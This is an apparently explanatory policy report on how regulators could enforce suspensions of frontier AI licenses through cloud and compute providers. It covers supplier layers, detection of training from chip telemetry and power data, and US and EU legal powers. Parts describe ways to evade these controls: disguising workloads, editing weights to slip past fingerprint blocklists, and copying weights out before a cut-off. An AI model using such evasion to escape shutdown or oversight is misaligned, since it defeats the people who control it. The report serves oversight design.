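# Enforcing AI license suspension through cloud and compute providers

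## License suspension, computing power and the case for ordering the supplier

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States the term usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a few others close behind. Some lawmakers and researchers want such companies to need a government license, as nuclear operators do. A regulator could then suspend the license, temporarily withdrawing permission to train, run or sell specified models. The developer could regain permission, typically by fixing the fault that led to the suspension.

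A regulator that suspends a license can order the developer to stop (a developer-side order) or order a compute provider to stop supplying that developer (a provider-side order). A compute provider is a company that operates AI chips and makes them available to others by cloud rental or dedicated lease. Frontier models need enormous numbers of these chips, and many developers rent them. This makes provider-side orders attractive, because the provider can switch off the chips it rents out even if the developer ignores an order to stop.

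### What a license would permit and a suspension would forbid

The license could cover three activities: training a model, using it internally and selling access to it. Internal use means the developer's own staff run the finished model, for instance to write software or help design the next model, whether or not customers see it. Sale means outsiders get access through the developer's app, a programming interface or another company's service.

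A law can license the training and operation of AI models separately. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers nuclear power as one pattern for AI, where a reactor builder needs a permit for construction and a separate license for operation. A similar AI law could let a developer train a model but withhold permission to run it. The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill of December 2026, would require a license for release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start earlier, authorizing developers to train potentially risky systems only if they submit to oversight.

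The most detailed description of a suspension comes from a bill that would not create a developer license. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of a House bill that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could request an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day,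 and willful disobedience would be a crime.

A suspension's length and scope both affect how suppliers can enforce it. If a supplier needs a month to find and stop the right machines, a 45-day order is mostly over before it takes effect. If a suspension covers only sale, training stays lawful, so a supplier that shut down every machine the developer rents would exceed the regulator's order. A suspension of all three activities is simpler to carry out because the supplier does not have to find out what each machine is doing.

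### Where licensing stands in late 2026

No US statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, before the politics turned against regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (elementary calculations). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists this threshold among several that regulators use as a stand-in for capability. The presumption creates duties for the developer, but the developer does not have to apply for a permit first.

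US government practice has moved ahead of the law. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government may review a new model for up to 30 days, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on its own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, a reversal that Chatham House's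 *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats as part of a volatile pattern.

On June 26, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration agreed to a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes these steps together as licensing in all but name. That description fits model releases fairly well but fits training poorly, since none of the steps required permission to begin a training run. There are also no public rules under which anyone could be suspended. The administration finalized its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI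 models remains hidden*. A separate White House accord with six companies now has deadlines, including December 31 for hiring an outside auditor, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary.

Congress has not enacted an AI licensing law. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would create what *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a full licensing regime, with approval required before release.

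Enforcement matters before any license exists, partly because the drafting is happening now, and if a statute gives suppliers no duties, the regulator can give orders only to the developer. Another reason is an older concern about evidence. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that governments were writing rules for AI developers without practical means to detect violations or respond to them, and that they often relied on what the companies reported about themselves.

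In the June episode, according to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the weakness minor. It obeyed once the request became an order, so the case offers little evidence about developers that defy orders. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a laboratory overseen by contract could withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad if it faced a halt to years of work. The paper proposes that cloud providers, funders and insurers make supervision a condition of doing business. It concedes that this "will not hold the unwilling", for whom it recommends statutory licensing and sanctions.

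### Training, inference and the amount of compute they take

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, used to train and run AI models. During training, a program feeds the model vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A company runs inference both when it uses its model internally and when it sells access to it.

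The July FRONTIER Act would cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A good data center chip of 2023 sustained, in practice, about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second when training models, so one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to reach that threshold. Thirty thousand of them working together would need a little over three months. Newer chips shorten the time, but frontier developers have used much of the gain to train larger models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite an estimate that the compute used for training had grown 55 million-fold since 2010.

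Inference is also easier to distribute than training. A large training run has needed many chips in one place because they must constantly exchange results, and Heim and colleagues treated this as a technical requirement in 2024. Each inference request is small, so a developer can spread its users over many data centers.

A supplier can deny a developer the use of particular machines only until the developer finds a substitute. Neither kind of interruption destroys the model. A developer that loses its machines during a training run can resume from its last saved copy on other machines. A developer that loses its inference capacity loses its service, but it keeps the weights, a file that anyone with enough compute can run.

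### The layers of supply

"The supplier" is shorthand for several kinds of business. A single company often fills more than one of these places.

| Layer | What it contributes | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs and sells AI chips | Future deliveries |
| Chip owner | Holds title to the chips and may lease them out | The lease |
| Data center landlord | Provides the building, power and cooling | Space and electricity |
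| Cloud operator | Runs the machines and gives customers remote access | Access to the machines |
| Reseller | Buys capacity from an operator and sells it on | The customer's share of that capacity |
| Hosted model service | Sells access to a developer's model on a cloud company's own machines | A sales channel |

The sharpest difference is between selling chips and renting them out. Egan and Heim point out, in discussing export controls, that a government cannot call back a chip once it has left the country, or control what the buyer does with it. With remote access, the operator can cut off the customer's computing power at any time. A developer can also buy chips itself. It may put them in rented space (colocation), where it has a landlord but no cloud operator, or in its own building, where they form a self-owned cluster, meaning linked AI chips that it owns and operates for its own use.

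Heim and colleagues define compute providers as firms that give customers flexible access to hardware. They exclude hosted services, which sell access to a ready-made model, but add that their measures could help there too. The exclusion would matter for a license suspension, because a hosted service is one way a suspended model reaches paying customers.

Marram, an invented developer, owns no chips. It trains its next model on 40,000 chips in one building. An investment fund bought them from the maker and leases them to a cloud operator. The operator keeps them in space rented from a landlord and has promised Marram the use of all of them for three years. Marram's chatbot runs elsewhere, on computing capacity that a reseller rents from a second cloud operator. A third cloud company sells Marram's model to businesses through its hosted model service, on its own chips and under its own contracts.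 In total, seven firms stand between Marram and its hardware or customers.

Suppose a regulator suspends Marram's license completely and sends a provider-side order to the first cloud operator. The training run stops, but the chatbot stays up. The second operator may have the reseller on its customer list instead of Marram, so it might search the list in good faith and find nobody to cut off. The third cloud company rents no machines to Marram but runs Marram's model for its own customers, so an order to stop supplying Marram would clearly apply only if it also named the model. The landlord could cut the electricity, but that would also cut off any other tenant on the same supply. The chip maker has already been paid and can only refuse the next shipment. The regulator would therefore need to know Marram's contracts, and some of its suppliers' contracts, before writing any orders.

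### The argument in four premises

Governments already require private companies to enforce rules in other industries. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must refuse to board certain passengers, and to banks, which must identify their customers and block illicit payments. They propose four roles for compute providers, including that of enforcer, which would include refusing compute to a developer without a license. They see practical advantages in this because one provider usually serves several AI companies, and the few customers who matter can be identified by their heavy use of compute. They present the scheme as a complement to rules for developers and say the concept needs more work before it could become law.

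The argument for enforcing a suspension this way has four premises:

1. A frontier developer cannot work without large amounts of compute.
2. Other companies supply most of that compute.
3. A supplier can stop the developer quickly and selectively.
4. The law can bind a supplier, and the supplier will obey more readily than the developer.

Therefore a regulator can enforce a license suspension through suppliers.

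The following sections test these premises, beginning with what a supplier can physically switch off. "Work" in premise 1 covers training, internal use and sale, which may need very different amounts of compute. Premise 2 describes the industry as a whole, but a suspension applies to one company. If that company owns a large enough cluster, the amount of compute its competitors rent makes no difference to the regulator.

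Premise 3 requires both speed and selectivity, which can conflict. The fastest action is to cut off everything the developer rents. Stopping only the suspended activity, without disrupting the developer's lawful work or other customers on the same machines, requires more knowledge of what is running where.

Premise 4 is partly about law and partly about motive. The supplier is usually expected to give in first because obeying loses it the revenue from one customer, whereas the developer may lose its whole business. But some suppliers also invest in the developer, so they have their own money at stake in its survival. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its compute providers, and that it was reportedly the partner that told the government about the weakness in Fable's safeguards. If the reports are right, Amazon's investment did not stop it from reporting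 the problem.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the supplier route can work, not that it works better than writing to the developer. The June letter set a high standard for that comparison. Commerce sent it to Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and both models were offline within hours.

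## What a compute provider can switch off

A compute provider's staff can cut power to its machines or disconnect them, and its management software controls which customers can use which chips. Either form of control is enough to stop a developer's work completely. Premise 3 also requires a supplier to be selective, and how selective a provider can be depends on how much it knows about the jobs on its machines.

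### Four roles and their feasibility

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A securer protects a developer's weights and data from theft. A record keeper records who rented which machines and for how long. A verifier checks facts about the customer, such as its identity or whether it is training a large model. An enforcer restricts or ends the customer's access. A license suspension needs the last three roles, because the provider has to find the developer's machines and, if the suspension is partial, tell forbidden jobs from permitted ones.

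The same paper rated how feasible each role was with the technology that providers had at the time. It rated record keeping as highly feasible, since providers already collected most of the data for billing. Verification was only partly feasible. A provider could probably confirm a large customer's identity and recognize a large training run, but it could not check which model or dataset a job used without looking at the customer's code or data.

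An account-level cut-off ends a customer's access to the provider's machines, whatever runs on them. Heim and colleagues called this "highly feasible" and noted that providers widely use it. A model-level cut-off stops one model while the customer's other work continues. They judged this impossible at the time unless the provider could observe code or data directly, though some technical effort might change that.

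A developer typically rents machines and installs its own software on them, and the provider has no reason to know what that software is. Providers' terms of service generally bar them from looking at customer data without permission, except to keep the machines working or when the law requires it.

### What the provider sees

Heim and colleagues compiled an inventory of providers' data from privacy policies and conversations with the companies. The table condenses it.

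| Information | Examples | What the provider can learn | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, bank account, internet addresses | Who is renting | Often, with false details |
| Billing records | Number of chips, hours of use | The most compute any job could have used | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Which machines work together, and probably on what type of job | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
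| Chip measurements | Processor and memory use | The type of job, more precisely | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents | Code, data, weights | Which model is running | The provider normally cannot look |

Billing records are crude but hard to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that use them to calculate the total number of operations each customer has run. The provider multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed in use, and the running time in seconds. Marram, the invented developer, trains on 40,000 chips. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 percent of it, the cluster performs about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day and would pass the July FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 72 days. The total does not show what the chips were doing, but it is an upper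 limit on the computation used by any single job.

A provider can find out what its chips are doing without reading the code by using workload classification, which sorts jobs by type from their outward signs. The evidence for it has improved since 2024. Heim and colleagues cited research classifiers that were 95 percent accurate at telling AI jobs apart, but warned that a 5 percent error rate might still be too high when false alarms go to a regulator. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observed that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

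Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They read basic counters on Nvidia chips once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. A provider could therefore rely on the method to detect undisguised training, but much less to detect training that a developer is trying to hide.

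Training may also be detectable from a building's power use, without access to its computers. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate together for a moment and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. User requests arrive irregularly and don't produce this regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks the pattern even when its speed changes. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

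Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the regular rhythm of training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, and at its strongest it hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, varying the work this way meant that a developer needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

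However, all the power readings were simulated. Other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. The simulation treated small background training jobs as normal, so the results apply to one dominant run in a building.

None of these measurements identifies a model. Identifying one requires examining the job's contents, and confidential computing makes this harder by using a sealed area of the processor, known as a trusted execution environment, to hide the job's code and data even from the company that operates the machine. The operator can still switch the machine off, so an account-level cut-off works as before, but a provider can no longer carry out a model-level cut-off by inspecting the job.

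The same hardware could also help a regulator, because a trusted execution environment can issue a signed statement of what software it has loaded. A developer could use this to prove which model it is running without handing over the weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that monitoring the content of rented machines might have to wait for advances in this technology. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing models in use and put this one roughly two to three years from deployment. Cloud companies already rent out machines with the necessary hardware, but the main services that sell access to models do not offer such proofs.

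### Carrying out a complete cut-off

Suppose a regulator suspends all of Marram's activities and orders the operator of its 40,000-chip cluster to stop supplying it. The operator first looks for everything Marram rents. The main account is obvious because very few customers rent on that scale. Other accounts may be in the name of a research subsidiary, a start-up Marram bought or a contractor. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing from the checks banks use to identify the "beneficial owner" of a high-risk customer's account, meaning whoever ultimately controls it. The regulator could shorten the search by attaching a list of affiliates to its order.

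The operator should then refuse requests for new capacity, including renewals, before it stops any running job. Large customers often use software that automatically requests replacement machines when some fail. If the operator shut down the cluster while still accepting requests, Marram's software might restart the same work on other machines in the operator's network.

To halt the work, the operator has to shut down the running jobs, which it can do through its management software or by turning the machines off remotely. A training run then loses any progress made since its last saved copy. A warning would let Marram save its progress first, but it would also give Marram time to take its weights elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Marram could transfer a file that size in under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

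The operator also has to revoke the passwords and digital keys that Marram's staff and programs use to log in. This prevents Marram from starting new jobs or opening its stored files. The shutdown is still necessary because a program that is already running may not need to log in again. Some keys are temporary and keep working until they expire, often hours later, so the operator has to cancel those as well.

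Stored data needs different treatment from running jobs. If the operator deleted Marram's files, it could turn a temporary suspension into a permanent loss and destroy evidence. If it left them accessible, Marram could download its weights and continue with another provider. The operator can avoid both problems by keeping the files but blocking changes and downloads, even if it cannot read them because they are encrypted. Marram may still need some of its records, such as for a hearing, so a well-drafted order would allow supervised access.

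The last step is to confirm the shutoff. The audit proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would work for this, because Marram's daily total should fall to zero. In that proposal, the provider gathers the records and does the calculations itself, which is a weakness if it has an interest in protecting its customer. A power meter outside the operator's control would be a useful second check on a building that only Marram uses, but it would be much less useful once the operator had rented the same chips to somebody else.

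An operator can take all of these steps on its own machines without Marram's help. The gaps Heim and colleagues listed in 2024 were administrative: there were no formal rules on when a developer may have compute, no official channels between providers and regulators, and no clear division of authority between them.

### When the suspension covers only training

A narrower order might bar Marram from training but let it keep selling its existing chatbot. This would be easy to enforce because Marram trains with one cloud operator and serves its users through another. The first operator would close Marram's account, and the second would not have to act.

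Switching off training alone is much harder if Marram trains models and serves users on the same rented chips. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center like this, where users' requests get priority and training jobs use the remaining capacity. Sharing keeps expensive chips busy, but no machine is permanently assigned to training. If Marram assigns the jobs itself, the operator has one customer with one large reservation and can't tell from its rental records which part to cut off.

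The operator could ask Marram to declare which jobs are training and which are inference, and use a classifier to check. Heim and colleagues describe a similar process, with closer investigation when the classifier is unsure. A false alarm could take down a lawful product, and a missed detection would let the forbidden training continue. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model produces large numbers of answers during training, and the developer's software adjusts the weights according to how well they score. Producing those answers is inference, so much of the work can look like serving customers.

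Rationing compute avoids the need to classify anything. Providers can already reduce a customer's compute, and the ceiling from the billing records then limits how much hidden training is possible. If the chatbot needs 2,000 chips and the operator withdraws the rest, Marram could use all 2,000 for secret training throughout a 45-day order and still perform only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The limit is much looser for a popular product that needs 20,000 chips, with which Marram could reach 31 percent of the threshold. Improving a finished model can also take much less compute than training a new one, and Marram would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how many chips its chatbot needs.

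The operator can therefore suspend training without Marram's help, and leave the product running, if the two use separate machines. If they share machines, the operator can still limit training without help, but to stop all of it and keep the product running, it needs Marram's cooperation or a classifier that Marram cannot fool.

### When the suspension covers a single model

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it kept its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw only those two models from its own services because it controls the software that sends each request to a model.

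A company that only rents out the machines does not control that software. Suppose Marram runs an old model and a suspended new one on the same rented chips. The company can measure how hard the chips are working, but two language models answering questions may produce very similar measurements. If legally compelled, it could search Marram's files for the suspended model's weights. It would need a reference copy or some other way to recognize them, and encryption or confidential computing could defeat the search.

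Signed statements from the hardware could eventually solve part of this problem. The regulator would record a digital fingerprint of the suspended model, a short code calculated from its weights, and the operator would refuse to run any model that matched it. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so Marram could evade a list of forbidden models with a trivial edit. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, because an altered model would not be on it, but Marram would then need approval for every routine update. Ansari lists lying about which model is running as one of the threats such systems must withstand.

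For now, the operator cannot by itself carry out an order against a single model on rented machines. It can threaten to close Marram's whole account unless Marram itself withdraws the model. The operator would then need a way to check that Marram had complied. If the model is on public sale, the regulator could partly check by trying to use it, but this would not show whether Marram was still using the model internally.

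### When the model runs in a cloud company's own service

In a hosted model service, the cloud provider runs the model instead of renting machines to the developer to run it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps the models in dedicated deployment accounts that their developers cannot access. If AWS closed every account through which Anthropic rents machines, Bedrock's copy of Anthropic's model would keep serving customers.

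AWS can obey an order that names the model. On June 12, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. AWS's status notice appeared about four hours after Anthropic received the government's letter. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the notice, which told customers they could keep using all other models. When the restrictions ended, AWS switched Fable 5 back on, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed on July 1 that it was working.

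AWS did not have to read anyone's data to do this, because a customer of a hosted service chooses a model by name and the cloud company can stop accepting that name. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes Bedrock's security model as "zero operator access", with limited exceptions in which AWS may store or review what customers send and receive. Cutting off a model is compatible with that level of privacy. The pessimistic 2024 rating still holds for rented machines but not for hosted services.

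Ansari also found that commercial services already have the technology to control access to each deployed model and to switch a deployment off. His ratings record only that the technology is in use, and he warns that it is dependable only if the company running the model cooperates. In a hosted service that company is the cloud provider, so enforcement depends on whether the provider obeys the order. The June episode does not show whether it would, because AWS acted at Anthropic's request and did not have to overrule the company.

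One cloud company may also sell the same model in two ways. When Fable 5 went on sale, AWS (2026) offered it through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates the latter, and AWS provides its billing and login. AWS could presumably shut out all of that platform's customers by refusing their logins, but withdrawing a single model would fall to Anthropic as the operator.

Other companies could also cut off access. Vercel runs a gateway that passes users' requests on to models from many developers. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, it told those users that they had lost Fable 5 but could still use Anthropic's other models. Anthropic announced on June 30 that its own services would offer Fable 5 again the next day, and that it would restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. A regulator that wanted to remove such a model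 through suppliers would have to reach each of the three clouds. If only the gateway stopped offering the model, the clouds could still sell it, but if Anthropic and all three clouds stopped, the gateway couldn't offer it either.

A cloud company can thus carry out an order to suspend a single model on a hosted service it operates without the developer's help, while the developer may need the cloud company's cooperation. Anthropic had to ask AWS, and if AWS had refused, an order addressed only to Anthropic would not have stopped AWS from selling the model.

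### What a cut-off leaves intact

Even after a complete cut-off, Marram still has its employees, who know how they built the model and can keep writing code and planning the next training run. It probably also has the model's weights, since a two-terabyte file fits on a portable drive and a careful company keeps backups outside any one provider's buildings. Freezing the first operator's storage would not affect those copies, and running the model for a few users takes far fewer chips than training it did.

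The operator also cannot see what a customer does outside its own network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that billing records do not cover a customer's own machines or its purchases from other providers, and that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform where cloud providers would share information about their customers' use of compute. Such a platform could help a regulator find the developer's next supplier, if that supplier took part and knew who its customer was.

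## What governments can demand of compute providers under general law

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law that binds developers but does not mention their suppliers. The regulator suspends Marram's license, Marram keeps training, and the regulator wants the operator of the 40,000-chip cluster to cut Marram off. The operator can do so without Marram's help, but Premise 4 also requires that the law can compel the operator to do it. Without a statute that covers suppliers, the regulator would have to rely on the operator's contract with Marram, court orders, or the operator's fear of a lawsuit.

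### The provider's own contract

Cloud contracts usually give the provider a right to suspend service. AWS's standard customer agreement lets AWS suspend a customer whose use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, and end the agreement to comply with the law or with requests from government bodies. Under terms like these, a letter from the regulator might let the operator stop serving Marram without breaching their contract, even if the letter had no legal force.

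After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, AWS used its contractual rights to cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, without an order from any government body. It cited posts that encouraged violence and told Parler that service would end the next night. Parler went offline and asked a federal court to make AWS restore its account, but the judge refused. Parler was back online about five weeks later with other suppliers.

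The weakness of this route is that the operator is allowed to suspend service but not required to. An operator that has invested in Marram, or borrowed money against Marram's rent, has good reasons to keep the cluster running. Frontier developers also negotiate their own contracts, and one that commits to years of payments for tens of thousands of chips will probably insist on terms that make it harder for the operator to stop service.

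The regulator can put only limited informal pressure on the operator. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers and banks to drop it over its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Suspending a license for a documented safety fault is very different from punishing speech. But if Marram had recently criticized the regulator in public, a threatening call from the regulator to Marram's cloud operator could give Marram a strong case.

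### Injunctions that reach a developer's suppliers

The regulator could instead sue Marram and ask a federal court for an injunction against further training. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them who has actual notice of the order. The regulator therefore would not have to sue the cloud operator. It could send the operator a copy of the injunction, and if the operator then helped Marram disobey it, the court could hold the operator in contempt.

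Courts have disagreed about when an internet company's ordinary service amounts to active concert. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court declined to bind a website that had left defamatory posts online after a judge ordered the people who wrote them to take them down. The website had done nothing to help those people since the injunction. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a New York judge did bind Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, because it kept connecting visitors to a pirate music service after learning of an injunction. Marram's operator looks more like Cloudflare, since its machines would be doing the forbidden work continuously. It could still argue that it was an independent business carrying out an older contract and had no part in Marram's defiance.

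A court can remove much of this doubt by naming the suppliers in the order. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Pricewert, a hosting company accused of serving distributors of malicious software and child pornography. A California judge issued a temporary order requiring the data centers and internet carriers that supplied Pricewert to stop. A regulator would want a similar order against Marram, and the FTC obtained this one without a statute about data centers. But Pricewert was an alleged haven for criminals and had few defenders, and a judge might hesitate longer before shutting down a company with millions of lawful users.

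The regulator also needs a law that entitles it to sue the developer, and it has to persuade a judge. A temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. The operator is liable only for helping Marram do what the court has forbidden, so if the injunction covers a single model on shared machines, the operator may be unable to tell whether it is helping Marram violate the injunction.

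### Orders to third parties under the All Writs Act

The All Writs Act of 1789 allows federal courts to issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to the exercise of their own powers. The leading case on using it against third parties is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). A court had allowed the FBI, which was investigating an illegal gambling business, to record the numbers dialed on two telephones. The court ordered the telephone company to provide lines and technical help, but the company refused to comply with part of the order. The Supreme Court sided with the FBI, holding that a court may give orders to people who have done nothing wrong if they are in a position to frustrate its decisions.

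The Supreme Court gave several reasons that are relevant to cloud operators. The gamblers were using the company's lines, so the company was connected to the matter. The help was easy to give, the FBI would pay for it, and the company regularly used the same recording devices. The FBI also had no other practical way to do the job.

If Marram were defying an injunction, much of this reasoning would apply. The operator's machines would be running the forbidden job, closing an account is a routine task, and the court might have no other effective way to stop the training. The operator's best reply would be that the order places a heavier burden on it. The telephone company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and it lost almost nothing by cooperating, whereas the operator could lose its largest customer.

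A model-level cut-off would be harder to obtain, because the operator might have to build tools it does not have. The FBI faced this problem in 2016, when it asked Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. A judge in California ordered Apple to help, Apple objected, and the government withdrew after it found another way into the phone. In a separate Brooklyn case, Judge James Orenstein refused a similar request. He reasoned that Congress had considered imposing such duties on companies like Apple but had not done so, and that a court should not use a general statute to fill the gap.

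Under Orenstein's argument, if Congress debated a shutdown duty for compute providers and then passed an AI licensing law without one, Marram's operator could cite the omission against a shutdown order. The act also empowers only courts, so an agency that had suspended a license would still need a case in court before a judge could order the operator to do anything.

### Liability for a customer's wrongs

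A provider might cut off a suspended developer without being ordered to if it expected to be held liable for the developer's wrongdoing. The Supreme Court weakened that incentive in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers they had repeatedly reported for copying music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will use its service to infringe copyright. The provider must intend the infringement, which a plaintiff can show only if the provider encouraged it or offered a service tailored to it.

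By that standard, an operator that kept renting chips to Marram after reading about the suspension would probably not be liable. Even if it assembled the cluster specially for Marram, the same chips can also do lawful work. *Cox* was a copyright case, though, and Congress could write a stricter rule for AI licensing. People harmed by a suspended model could also try suing under state negligence law. In any case, damages would come too late to enforce a suspension. The record companies in *Cox* sued in 2018 and waited eight years for a decision, while the provisional order in the July FRONTIER Act would last 45 days.

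### The European Union's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that the "provider" of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk. A provider that fails to comply with a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

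"Provider" in the act means the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Anthropic is the provider of Claude, and Marram is the provider of its own model. A company that only rents out machines is not a provider, so an order under Article 93 is directed at the developer. The Commission could fine Marram for keeping its model on sale, but it could not use the article to make a data center in Frankfurt stop hosting Marram. The power also concerns models on the market and was not written to halt a training run.

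EU product law gives authorities a last resort against third parties. A separate regulation on product safety, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, allows authorities facing a serious risk to have content removed from a website or app. If that fails and they have no other effective means, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. An authority might use this power to block Marram's chatbot from European users, but Marram's chips would keep running because the power applies to the interface through which a product reaches the public.

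### The order to isolate Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government tried to cut an AI developer off from a large part of the economy, although no statute allowed it. The dispute was about a contract rather than a license, but the order would have covered the developer's compute suppliers.

The Department of Defense had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025, it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of them. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defense work, or he might instead use the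 Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of February 27, President Trump posted an instruction telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

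Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, and they share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Microsoft and Oracle. Read literally, Hegseth's post required them to give up either Anthropic or the Pentagon as a customer. It covered both rented chips and hosted model services, and it made no exception for civilian work. The post also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, although Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms.

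Federal agencies obeyed almost at once. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform that same day. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

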